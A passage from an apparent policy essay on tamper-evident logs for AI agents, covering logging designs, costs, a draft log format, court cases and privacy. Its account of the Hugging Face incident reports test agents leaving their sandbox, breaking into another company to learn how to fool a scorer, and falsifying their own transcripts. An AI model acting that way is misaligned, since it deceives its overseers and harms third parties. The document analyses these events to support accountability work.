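The intruder can still write whatever he likes from 15:00 onwards, with valid codes. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges the same limit and does not guarantee the truth of entries written after an intruder has taken full control of the machine.

Crosby and Wallach object that forward integrity assumes an honest keeper who later suffers a break-in. An insurer that planned to rewrite its own log could copy each key before the recorder erased it. Replacing keys protects the insurer's records from intruders and from a misbehaving agent, but to protect the widow from the insurer, the law would need to require an independent witness to the log.

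### When an entry counts as stored

Computers usually hold new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If the gateway pays the garage and the power fails during that moment, the log entry for the payment is lost. No hash chain can reveal the loss, because the entry was never in the stored chain.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a logging system built around this problem. It checks a request against a fixed policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the entry has reached the disk or is still in memory, so if an operator chooses the fast mode, the receipt marks the entry as not yet durable.

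Forcing each log entry to disk made the system more than 100 times slower than in its fast mode. With four requests in progress at once, the median time per request rose from 0.14 milliseconds to 16, and the number of requests handled per second fell from about 27,000 to about 240. Adding more workers didn't help, because the system writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight.

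The insurer could easily use the slower mode. Its agent averages a little over one action a second, and an extra 16 milliseconds on each of 40 actions adds 0.64 seconds to a claim, compared with 12 seconds for the ethics checks in the earlier example. The gateway could therefore hold all payments until it had a receipt for a durable entry. The choice would be much harder for a stockbroker who measures delay in microseconds.

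RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops accepting requests if it fails to write an entry, since continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. After a restart, it discards a half-written final entry but rejects a log with damage anywhere else. In Beshane's measurements, reloading and checking 100,000 entries took less than a second, and building and signing a Merkle tree over them took about a tenth of a second.

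A receipt also makes it harder to drop an entry later. If the verifier keeps the receipt for its verdict on the widow's letter, it can challenge the insurer to produce the matching entry and proof that it is in the log. But Beshane acknowledges that, without an outside witness, the holder of the signing key can still create forks or leave out entries that it hasn't yet sealed into a tree. The software also wouldn't detect it if an operator restored the whole system from an older backup, which would erase the latest entries.

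All these measurements come from one independent researcher's prototype, running a single simple policy on one computer. Beshane is unusually frank that the released software for the system's earlier version did not reproduce its published performance claims. He removed the cryptographic component behind that version's more ambitious claims and kept only what he could test.

### What protection costs for an AI agent

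*Agent Flight Recorder* combines the hash chain, the Merkle tree and the outside checkpoint in a system made for AI agents. Each entry has eight parts, which record what the agent proposed to do, which checks it passed, who approved it, what ran, what changed as a result, what information the agent had consulted, what software it was using, and who had delegated the task to it. The entry omits the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and partly because some providers forbid customers to log it.

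Separate fields make the log easier to search. When researchers looked for the relevant policy check in one simulated attack, a text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A query on the right field returned just the correct one. The researchers wrote both the attack and the queries, so investigators of a real incident may see a smaller benefit.

According to the paper's results, the full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to log each event. A plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The paper's summary describes the totals as the added amounts. About one event in 100 took around 30 milliseconds because the system was closing a batch of entries and signing a checkpoint. In normal use, it could do that work in the background.

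The system uses a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many independent computers, as a witness. It sends the blockchain one 32-byte hash for each batch of entries. After running 100 such transactions on a test network, the researchers estimated that batches of 100 would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the insurer, that would be about $840 or $2.5 million a year, respectively. Both estimates depend on assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency.

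A law requiring tamper-evident logs would make the blockchain largely unnecessary, because it could name a neutral body to hold the checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends a blockchain where the parties to a dispute have not agreed on such a body in advance. Where they have, it says a time-stamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler. The researchers did not measure how their system compares with either alternative.

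The checkpoint also can't restore entries the insurer has lost. If a fire destroys the only copy, the hash proves that a log existed, but nobody can work out what was in it. The regulator would need a second copy of the entries as well as the checkpoints.

### A proposed common format

If every operator designs its own log, a regulator needs different software to read each one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and the current version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027.

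Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, not a standard. The IETF's web page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it under none of the organisation's publication streams. There are also competing drafts, including *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026). The IETF currently has no standard format for agents' logs that a law could require.

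Each record in Sharif's format names the agent, its software version, the type of action and the outcome, and contains the hash of the previous record. It may include only hashes of the raw inputs and outputs, not the raw data. A regulator would therefore have to get the text of the widow's letter from somewhere else, and could then check that its hash matched the one in the log. If the agent crashes, a later record has to document the gap. The draft also includes a way to replace a record when the operator must erase personal data in it.

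The August version adds a rule about timing, because a log written entirely after the event can't show that a check took place before the action. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a record of the decision before the agent moves money or changes anything outside itself, and calls for a second record of the result. This would double the number of entries for most of the insurer's important actions. A dishonest operator could still write both records afterwards and label one "pre-execution". That would violate the draft's rules, but the hash chain would still verify. Showing the true order would require a time-stamp from an outside service, which the draft makes optional.

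A larger gap is that the draft relies on hash chaining to make tampering detectable, but makes signatures optional and only recommends depositing hashes in a separate system. A log's keeper could follow every compulsory rule and still be able to rebuild the log in seconds. Each session also starts a new chain. If the insurer opened a new session for every claim, it could delete the widow's entire session without breaking a link in any of the others. A regulator that adopted the format would need to require that hashes be deposited in a separate system and that sessions be chained together.

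### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write files can usually overwrite its own log, unless someone has prevented it. The forged email with new bank details might also contain an instruction to delete the record of the payment. Even without an attacker, an agent that writes its own log entries may get them wrong, for example by recording an offer of 20,000 euros after sending one of 10,000. The next section covers the falsified records in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

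Many current agents do not protect their logs from tampering. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues studied open-source assistants like OpenClaw, which runs on its user's computer and can install extra skills. They reported that most kept a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool could overwrite. They then attacked four popular assistants by sending them chat messages, and were able to tamper with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not Nanobot. The attack worked on NemoClaw even though it was the only one of the four with any protection for its logs.

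The researchers allowed up to three attempts per attack and mostly used the recommended default settings. They chose personal assistants because these are more exposed than agents in tightly managed systems, so the result can't be used to estimate how many insurers have the same weakness. Still, it shows that a law can't assume agents come with trustworthy logs. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the software running the agent, not the agent's tools, be able to write to the log, and that the storage be append-only or tamper-evident.

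In the insurer's system, the gateway is the natural choice for recording the agent's actions. It handles the actual letter and payment, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of them, and it can sign entries with a key that the agent can't access. Sharif's draft recommends an independent recorder of this kind for all but the least trusted categories of agent. *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, builds independent recording into its design by having the platform that runs the log sign every statement, so an agent can't forge its own records.

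Sharif claims that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. That may be true of a recorder run by an outside company, but the insurer owns its gateway. Moving the recorder there keeps it out of the agent's reach, but the insurer's administrators could still get to it and, for example, switch it off for an hour. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests a partial remedy as future work. Special hardware can issue a signed statement of exactly which software a computer is running, so an outsider could check that the gateway was running an unmodified, published version. That would make it harder for an operator to disable the recorder unnoticed, although someone might still steal the hardware's key or send an action around the gateway.

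### An unaltered record may still be false or incomplete

Suppose the insurer gave the witness a checkpoint at 10:00 and now produces the widow's letter with a valid proof. The regulator can conclude that the logged letter hasn't changed since 10:00, provided the hash function is sound and the checkpoint is genuine. This also assumes that the witness didn't swap the checkpoint for a later one to help the insurer, which is a reason to have more than one witness.

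If the agent misheard a telephone call and logged "customer accepts the offer", the chain would preserve that false statement as well as it would a true one. A signature shows only who made the statement. Du and Chen (2026) treat this as normal in *Audita*, a system for assigning responsibility when groups of AI agents cause harm. A harmful command signed with a valid key passes every check on the record, and the record correctly attributes it to the person who signed it. Likewise, the insurer's log would be good evidence that the agent recorded an acceptance, but poor evidence that the widow gave one.

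The proof also doesn't show that the action was right. An entry might contain the genuine letter, the verifier's genuine signed "allow" and the correct time of posting, even though the letter offers half of what the insurer owes. Du and Chen's system can find an agent culpable only by comparing its recorded conduct with duties that people registered beforehand.

Missing entries are the hardest problem, since a letter sent by a route that bypasses the gateway never enters the log. Du and Chen point out that an auditor who relies on the record can't see influence that travelled outside the recorded channel. But if an entry is deleted after a checkpoint, the regulator can tell that something is missing. In *Audita*, destroyed evidence widens the range of responsibility that an agent might bear and never clears the agent outright. A legislature could adopt a similar rule and let a court draw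 its own conclusions when an operator can't produce an entry that it once committed to.

An omission from the insurer's log is easiest to discover when someone else recorded the same event. The bank has a list of payments, the verifier has a list of its verdicts, and the widow has her letter. If the verifier answered 100,000 requests on Tuesday and the insurer's log contains 99,960 verdicts, the regulator knows that 40 are missing. But if the agent opened the widow's medical file without good reason, and didn't consult the verifier or log the action, nobody outside the insurer would have a record to compare with the log.

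## What auditors and investigators learn from logs

Logging the insurer's letter helps the widow only if the gateway records the letter, the record survives unaltered, someone outside the insurer can read and understand it, and somebody acts on it. Hashes, checkpoints and witnesses protect the record against unnoticed changes, but they don't help with the other conditions.

Suppose each condition holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others. All five then hold in about 59% of cases, and perfect tamper evidence would raise that to 66%. If people act on what they find in only 30% of cases, all five conditions hold about 20% of the time, and perfect tamper evidence adds two percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters which condition is weakest in practice. An attack in July 2026 provides some evidence about that, because two companies and a small team of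 outsiders all tried to learn what AI agents had done from the records the agents left.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work alone in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves, 93% were among those 198, so the agents that looked for a way to cheat were mostly those with tasks they could not do.

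Hugging Face reconstructed an attack before it knew who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used a freely available model on its own computers. An external ethics check could make the same kind of false alarm, and an investigator without a second model would lose time when speed matters most.

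Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the records were the attacker's own. The agents had taken over a third party's computer as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them with its platform's records. Nobody had arranged for the logs on that computer to survive, so the reconstruction depended partly on luck.

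Hugging Face's records showed what the attacker did but not whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The same outside account also appeared in both companies' investigations, a match that neither company could have made from its own log alone.

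### Six days in OpenAI's offices

OpenAI let three outsiders read its records, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both organisations are non-profits that study risks from AI. After six days on the premises, the three reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

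The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This reasoning gave them evidence about the agents' motives, which records of actions could not settle. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, this was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check those classifications closely, and OpenAI's own report still describes the attack as a search for answers.

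Reading the material was harder than obtaining it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The three investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading, with roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. It made errors that they missed for some time, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have lied without their noticing. They still judged that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

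The insurer's log is far smaller, but a regulator would face the same problem. Reading one day's 100,000 entries at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, or an eight-hour day for 35 people.

### Who decides what an outsider may read

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned repairs. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They also had no access to the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents.

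Which records the investigators saw affected what they believed. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Cotra told The Indian Express that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. If they had written their report after only the first visit, they would have confidently made some false claims, even if every transcript had been genuine.

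OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no fee. But they acknowledge in a footnote that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings.

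Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI chose its own investigators and decided what they saw. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the study covered only a small part of the incident and arguably not the most important part. OpenAI replied that it had set an important precedent. It had given more access than any law required, which seems to support the critics' point, since the next company could give less.

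*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access: sending a model questions, examining its internal workings, and reading the documents, code and data that surround it. For the model that drove the attack, Wijk and colleagues had records and interviews with staff, but they could not question the model or examine its internal workings. Brundage and colleagues' paper on frontier AI auditing proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company. Six days on the company's terms is much closer to the lowest level than the highest. A law that gave the insurer's regulator "access to logs" without specifying further could lead to an investigation at almost any level.

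### Warnings that OpenAI already had

OpenAI had evidence of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking the same hacking test and using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the system that hosted the board. They rebuilt it and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

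The records behind these warnings were present and unaltered, but OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that Alabama's attorney general has since demanded information from OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so the same records may still lead to consequences.

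According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which cites Reuters, OpenAI ran its tests on a separate system that it did not monitor by default, and the tests produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

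OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company made this judgement itself, after it knew what to look for. The June alert also reached people, and they let the test run. Under a new rule that addresses that failure more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within thirty minutes that a severe alert is false.

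### What a tamper-evident log would have added

A requirement that covered only deployed systems would not have applied to these agents, because OpenAI was testing them internally. Even if it had applied, tamper-evident logs would have resolved only some of the investigators' doubts.

The investigators were unsure whether OpenAI had given them complete and genuine transcripts. The company attested that it had removed nothing, and they saw no sign that it had. They could have verified this if checkpoints had been stored outside the company. They also could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages on the message board, though they saw agents try and never saw one succeed. Comparing the board with an earlier checkpoint would have exposed any change made after that checkpoint. Both checks would have been useful, but they would have altered the main findings only if the records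 had been changed.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports might describe different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before they published. A hash chain would not have resolved the discrepancy, because it preserves false entries as well as true ones. Keeping false entries out requires a recorder that the agents cannot tamper with, like the insurer's gateway.

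Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' working environments had restarted. The investigators estimated that they had a bit more than 90% of the relevant activity. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times themselves. Better recording would have spared them that work, but tamper evidence would not have helped with it, or with the limits on scope, the amount of reading or the decision to let the test continue in June.

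### Records that only one side holds

The Hugging Face investigators at least had a company willing to give them access, but a log keeper that is also a party to a dispute has reasons to refuse the other side access.

Fujitsu supplied the British Post Office with an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, mostly the Post Office, brought cases against more than 900 sub-postmasters. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), the High Court found that errors in the software could cause such shortfalls and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

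Fujitsu kept a detailed audit record, and its witness statements described a digital seal that would reveal changes to the stored files. But the sub-postmasters had no direct access to that record. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it found no sign in many of the cases that the Post Office had obtained the audit data for the original proceedings.

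An independent keeper with a duty to give each sub-postmaster their branch's full record would have changed the trials considerably. Defence experts could have looked for duplicated transactions and entries made while the branch was shut. Regular checkpoints would have shown whether Fujitsu had inserted an entry into a period already recorded. But independent custody would not have corrected a false figure written by a software error. A jury might have found that figure even more convincing because it came from a sealed record in neutral hands.

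*Benavides v. Tesla* depended partly on a record that seemed not to exist. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for his phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible, and its verdict left the company owing about $243 million.

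According to evidence in the case, the car sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the file, but an expert working for them later recovered data from the car's computer showing that Tesla had received it. Tesla's lawyers blamed mistakes and denied that the company had hidden anything.

If the car had also sent a hash of the file to an outside witness, the plaintiffs could have proved from the start that the file existed and when the car had produced it. But they could not have read the file from its hash, so someone other than Tesla would still have needed a copy.

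### What an entry must contain

An accurate log is of little use if it leaves out what an investigator needs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the possible causes of an agent's harmful action into three groups: problems in the system, such as its training data; problems in the context, such as a hostile instruction hidden in a document; and the agent's misunderstanding of what the user wanted. They argue that to tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used.

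Suppose an insurer's AI agent offers a widow half of what she is owed. The cause could be that the provider's latest version of the model bargains harder than the one before, which an investigator can discover only if the log entry names the exact version. Someone could have planted an instruction in a garage's email, in which case the investigator needs the text of everything the agent read. Or the agent may have misread "half the roof is damaged" as "half the claim is valid", in which case the intermediate steps matter most. An entry that recorded only the offer letter, the time and the verifier's decision to allow it would not show which of these happened.

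The record should also include the agent's instructions. Forlini observes that OpenAI's report on the attack omits the prompt its researchers wrote for the agents. Readers therefore can't judge for themselves how clearly the agents were told to stay within bounds, although Wijk and colleagues confirm that the instructions allowed only one method of solving each task. In the insurer's case, an instruction to "close claims at the lowest figure the customer will accept" would explain the offer better than data about the letter would.

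Whether to record the agent's reasoning is a harder choice. The *Agent Flight Recorder* design leaves it out, while the investigators at OpenAI relied on it to work out why the agents had attacked. They also learned from it that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, which a list of commands could not have revealed. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its decision, and an operator might mistake a reassuring explanation for proof that the decision was sound. The reasoning is best recorded as a statement by the agent and checked against what the agent did.

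When several agents work together, their separate logs may not show how one influenced another. Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them before they could explain how the attack had spread. The insurer could make this tracing much easier by giving each claim an identifier that every agent must include in its log entries, and by logging messages between agents as well as letters to customers.

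In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an *ethical black box*, which would continuously record their sensor data and internal state, as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. They argue that investigators could not otherwise discover how and why a robot had caused an accident. If the care robot in the earlier example failed to call a nurse, the sensor data would show whether it had registered the patient's low glucose, and the internal data would show which rule it had applied. Investigators could then tell whether the robot had missed the reading or followed a bad rule, two faults that need different repairs.

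Comparing AI logs to flight recorders overstates what the recorders achieve on their own. Flight recorders have made flying safer largely because permanent investigation bodies recover them, know how to interpret them and publish recommendations that airlines and manufacturers take seriously. A law could require the insurer to install tamper-evident logs within a year, but building a similar investigation body for AI would take much longer.

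### Records that clear the innocent

Logs can also protect people from false accusations. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks where computers cannot rely on each other to behave correctly, and guarantees that a computer that has followed its program can always disprove an accusation. Each computer signs the messages it sends and keeps a tamper-evident log of all the messages it sends and receives. Other computers act as witnesses, running a copy of the same program on the logged inputs and comparing the results with what the computer sent. If a computer's misbehaviour affects others, they will eventually either have proof of it or continue to treat it as suspect because it doesn't respond.

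The replay only works if the program always gives the same output for the same input. Agents built on language models often don't, so a witness that reran the claims agent and got a more generous letter would have proved nothing. Signatures still protect these agents. In Du and Chen's *Audita*, nobody can attribute a command to an agent without that agent's signature, as long as its key is safe.

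Signed records would matter whenever two organisations blamed each other. Suppose the insurer claims that it sent the low offer only because the verifier approved it. The verifier can produce the insurer's signed request, which shows that the insurer left out the assessor's report. In another dispute, such records might clear the insurer by showing that it sent the full file and the verifier misjudged it.

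Signatures would have helped the sub-postmasters too. If every transaction at a branch had required a key that only the sub-postmaster held, an entry inserted by Fujitsu would have lacked the right signature, and the sub-postmaster could have proved that someone else had made it. But if a software error had altered a figure before the sub-postmaster signed it, the figure would still have counted against them, and the signature could have made the mistaken case look stronger.

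### Too late, unread or never written

Logs can limit some harm as well as record it. The most obvious objection to them, that they record harm without preventing it, is right for a single irreversible act. No record could have saved Naibel Benavides Leon. But much of the harm an AI system can do is repeated, and how much of it occurs depends on how soon somebody reads the log. If 20 of the insurer's 100 daily bad actions are its own wrongs against customers, a review after a week would come too late for 140 of those wrongs, and a review after a year too late for 7,300. Logs can also stop harm that is still under way. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because AI models were already sorting through its security records for suspicious patterns.

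The complaint that nobody reads logs is harder to answer, since OpenAI's staff did read some of theirs and carried on, but a regulator doesn't have to read everything. If 1% of the insurer's settlement letters are unfair, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one letter in 1,000 is unfair, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Tamper evidence makes such samples much more trustworthy. The insurer has to commit to its entries by sending a checkpoint before it learns which ones the regulator will choose, so it can't change the chosen letters afterwards without being detected. This is an advantage over an ordinary log only if the regulator has people to read the sample and the power to make the insurer stop.

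The last objection is that companies will record less if their records can be used against them. An insurer's lawyers may well prefer an agent that keeps no notes on why it made an offer, and managers could give awkward instructions by telephone instead of email. A legal duty to keep a log does not solve this, because the insurer can comply with short, vague entries. The law would have to specify what each entry contains, and courts would have to count a missing entry against the operator. *Benavides* suggests that missing data can already hurt a defendant, since the jury heard how the plaintiffs had recovered the file, though nobody can say how much that contributed to the verdict.

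International aviation rules address the fear of blame by having accident investigators look for causes, in order to prevent further accidents, without assigning liability. This encourages pilots and airlines to be frank. If the same approach were applied strictly to the insurer, the widow could not use the log to recover the other half of her money. A legislature could protect voluntary reports of near misses and staff comments on what went wrong, while leaving the letters, payments and verdicts available to the customers they concern. The insurer would still have a reason to write little in its required entries, so the regulator would have to keep checking that the entries contained enough information.

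## Privacy: what the verifier and the log reveal

A log entry detailed enough to explain the widow's low offer also contains a lot of information about her, as does the request that the gateway sends to the verifier. The check lets one body see people's dealings with many operators as they happen, while the log preserves data that the insurer would otherwise have deleted. A law could prevent either of these harms to privacy without preventing the other.

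### One claim, followed through both duties

Suppose the widow is claiming on her late husband's policy. The table follows four steps of the claim.

| Step | What the verifier receives | What stays in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the death certificate | The cause of death, if the request includes the document | The certificate's text, or a hash of it |
| The agent writes the offer | The letter, the assessor's figure and her emails | The same, plus the verdict and perhaps the agent's reasoning |
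| A claims handler reviews the letter | Nothing, unless the insurer reports the result | The handler's name, decision and time taken |
| The agent pays her | Her account number and the amount | The same, plus the bank's confirmation |

The log may hold more than the insurer intended. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent's message stream usually includes tool results and intermediate reasoning, so it can contain sensitive data that nobody meant to show the user. If a search for the widow's file also returns her daughter's medical history, a log that copies the stream will record both.

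The verifier can also easily receive more than it needs. To judge the offer, it needs only the letter, the policy terms and the assessor's figure, so the gateway could leave out the cause of death and replace the widow's name with a random number. But her emails may be the only evidence that the letter exploits her grief, and they could identify her even without her name, because few people in a small town lose a husband in a house fire in the same month.

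### A live view of many operators

If 50 insurers of this size submitted every action to one verifier, the verifier would see about 46 million claims a year, compared with about 900,000 for each insurer. It would learn about people who never chose to deal with it, much as certificate authorities learned about people's browsing through OCSP.

Change Healthcare, an American company that passes medical claims between healthcare providers and insurers, was in a similar position when criminals broke into its systems in February 2024. It later estimated that the breach had affected about 190 million people. A verifier could reduce this risk by deleting each request as soon as it had answered. A thief who had access for a week would then see about 875,000 claims instead of a year's worth. Deletion would not stop the verifier's staff from copying requests as they arrived.

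A verifier that kept its requests could also use them for other purposes. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' location and driving data without proper consent. Some of the data reached companies whose reports insurers used to set premiums. A verifier's records might similarly reveal which customers tend to accept low offers, and insurers would pay for that information. A law could forbid any reuse, but that would make the verifier's mistakes harder to correct, because real requests are the best material for testing and retraining it.

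Police could ask a verifier questions that no single insurer could answer. American police have used geofence warrants to make Google search its location records for every phone near a crime scene. Google later moved those records onto users' own phones, where it can't search them. After an arson attack, police might ask a verifier for everyone in the region who had claimed for burns that week. That could catch the arsonist, but most people on the list would be innocent. A verifier outside the US might still have to comply with American requests, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they store abroad.

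### What the log adds to the insurer's files

The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The insurer's log would cover about 456,000 claims in that time and 9 million over ten years. Insurers already keep claims files for years, so much of this information wouldn't be new. But the log would add drafts the agent never sent, documents it opened by mistake and its guesses about whether a customer was lying.

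The log would also record what the insurer's staff do. If a claims handler approves a 12-page referral in four seconds, a regulator should know, because nobody can review it properly in that time. But managers could use the same timings to rank handlers by speed, which would encourage handlers to read less.

In a related case in 2023, a customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S learned that staff had looked at his data, and he asked for their names. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could find out when and why they had looked, but could have their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights. The bank also had to take account of the employees' rights. An insurer could apply this to its log by recording handlers under code numbers that only an auditor can match to names. That would make it harder for managers to misuse the timings, though in a team of three they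 could probably guess which handler each code number belonged to.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming they had used its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all the logs, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to keep and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

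OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most businesses using its programming interface (API). It did not cover customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose requests OpenAI never stored. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025).

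The general duty lasted about four and a half months. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended it as of 26 September, with both sides' agreement. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the news organisations had listed. In October, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the stored data and that the company would not hand the data to anyone "at this time".

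The chats that OpenAI did have to hand over came from a different set. According to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the news organisations asked for 120 million logs and accepted the company's offer of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, with no chats from Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers. The sample also excluded temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill's bulletin *Special Edition* (2025).

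In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the news organisations' work. Wang rejected the proposal in November. OpenAI (2025) objected that her order invaded the privacy of millions of people who were not part of the lawsuit. It also said the news organisations had conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to their claims of copied output, but Wang did not accept that they had conceded this.

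Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Lee explains that even chats without copied articles could help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but considered them adequately protected because the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the material. He also noted that users had "voluntarily submitted" their chats to OpenAI.

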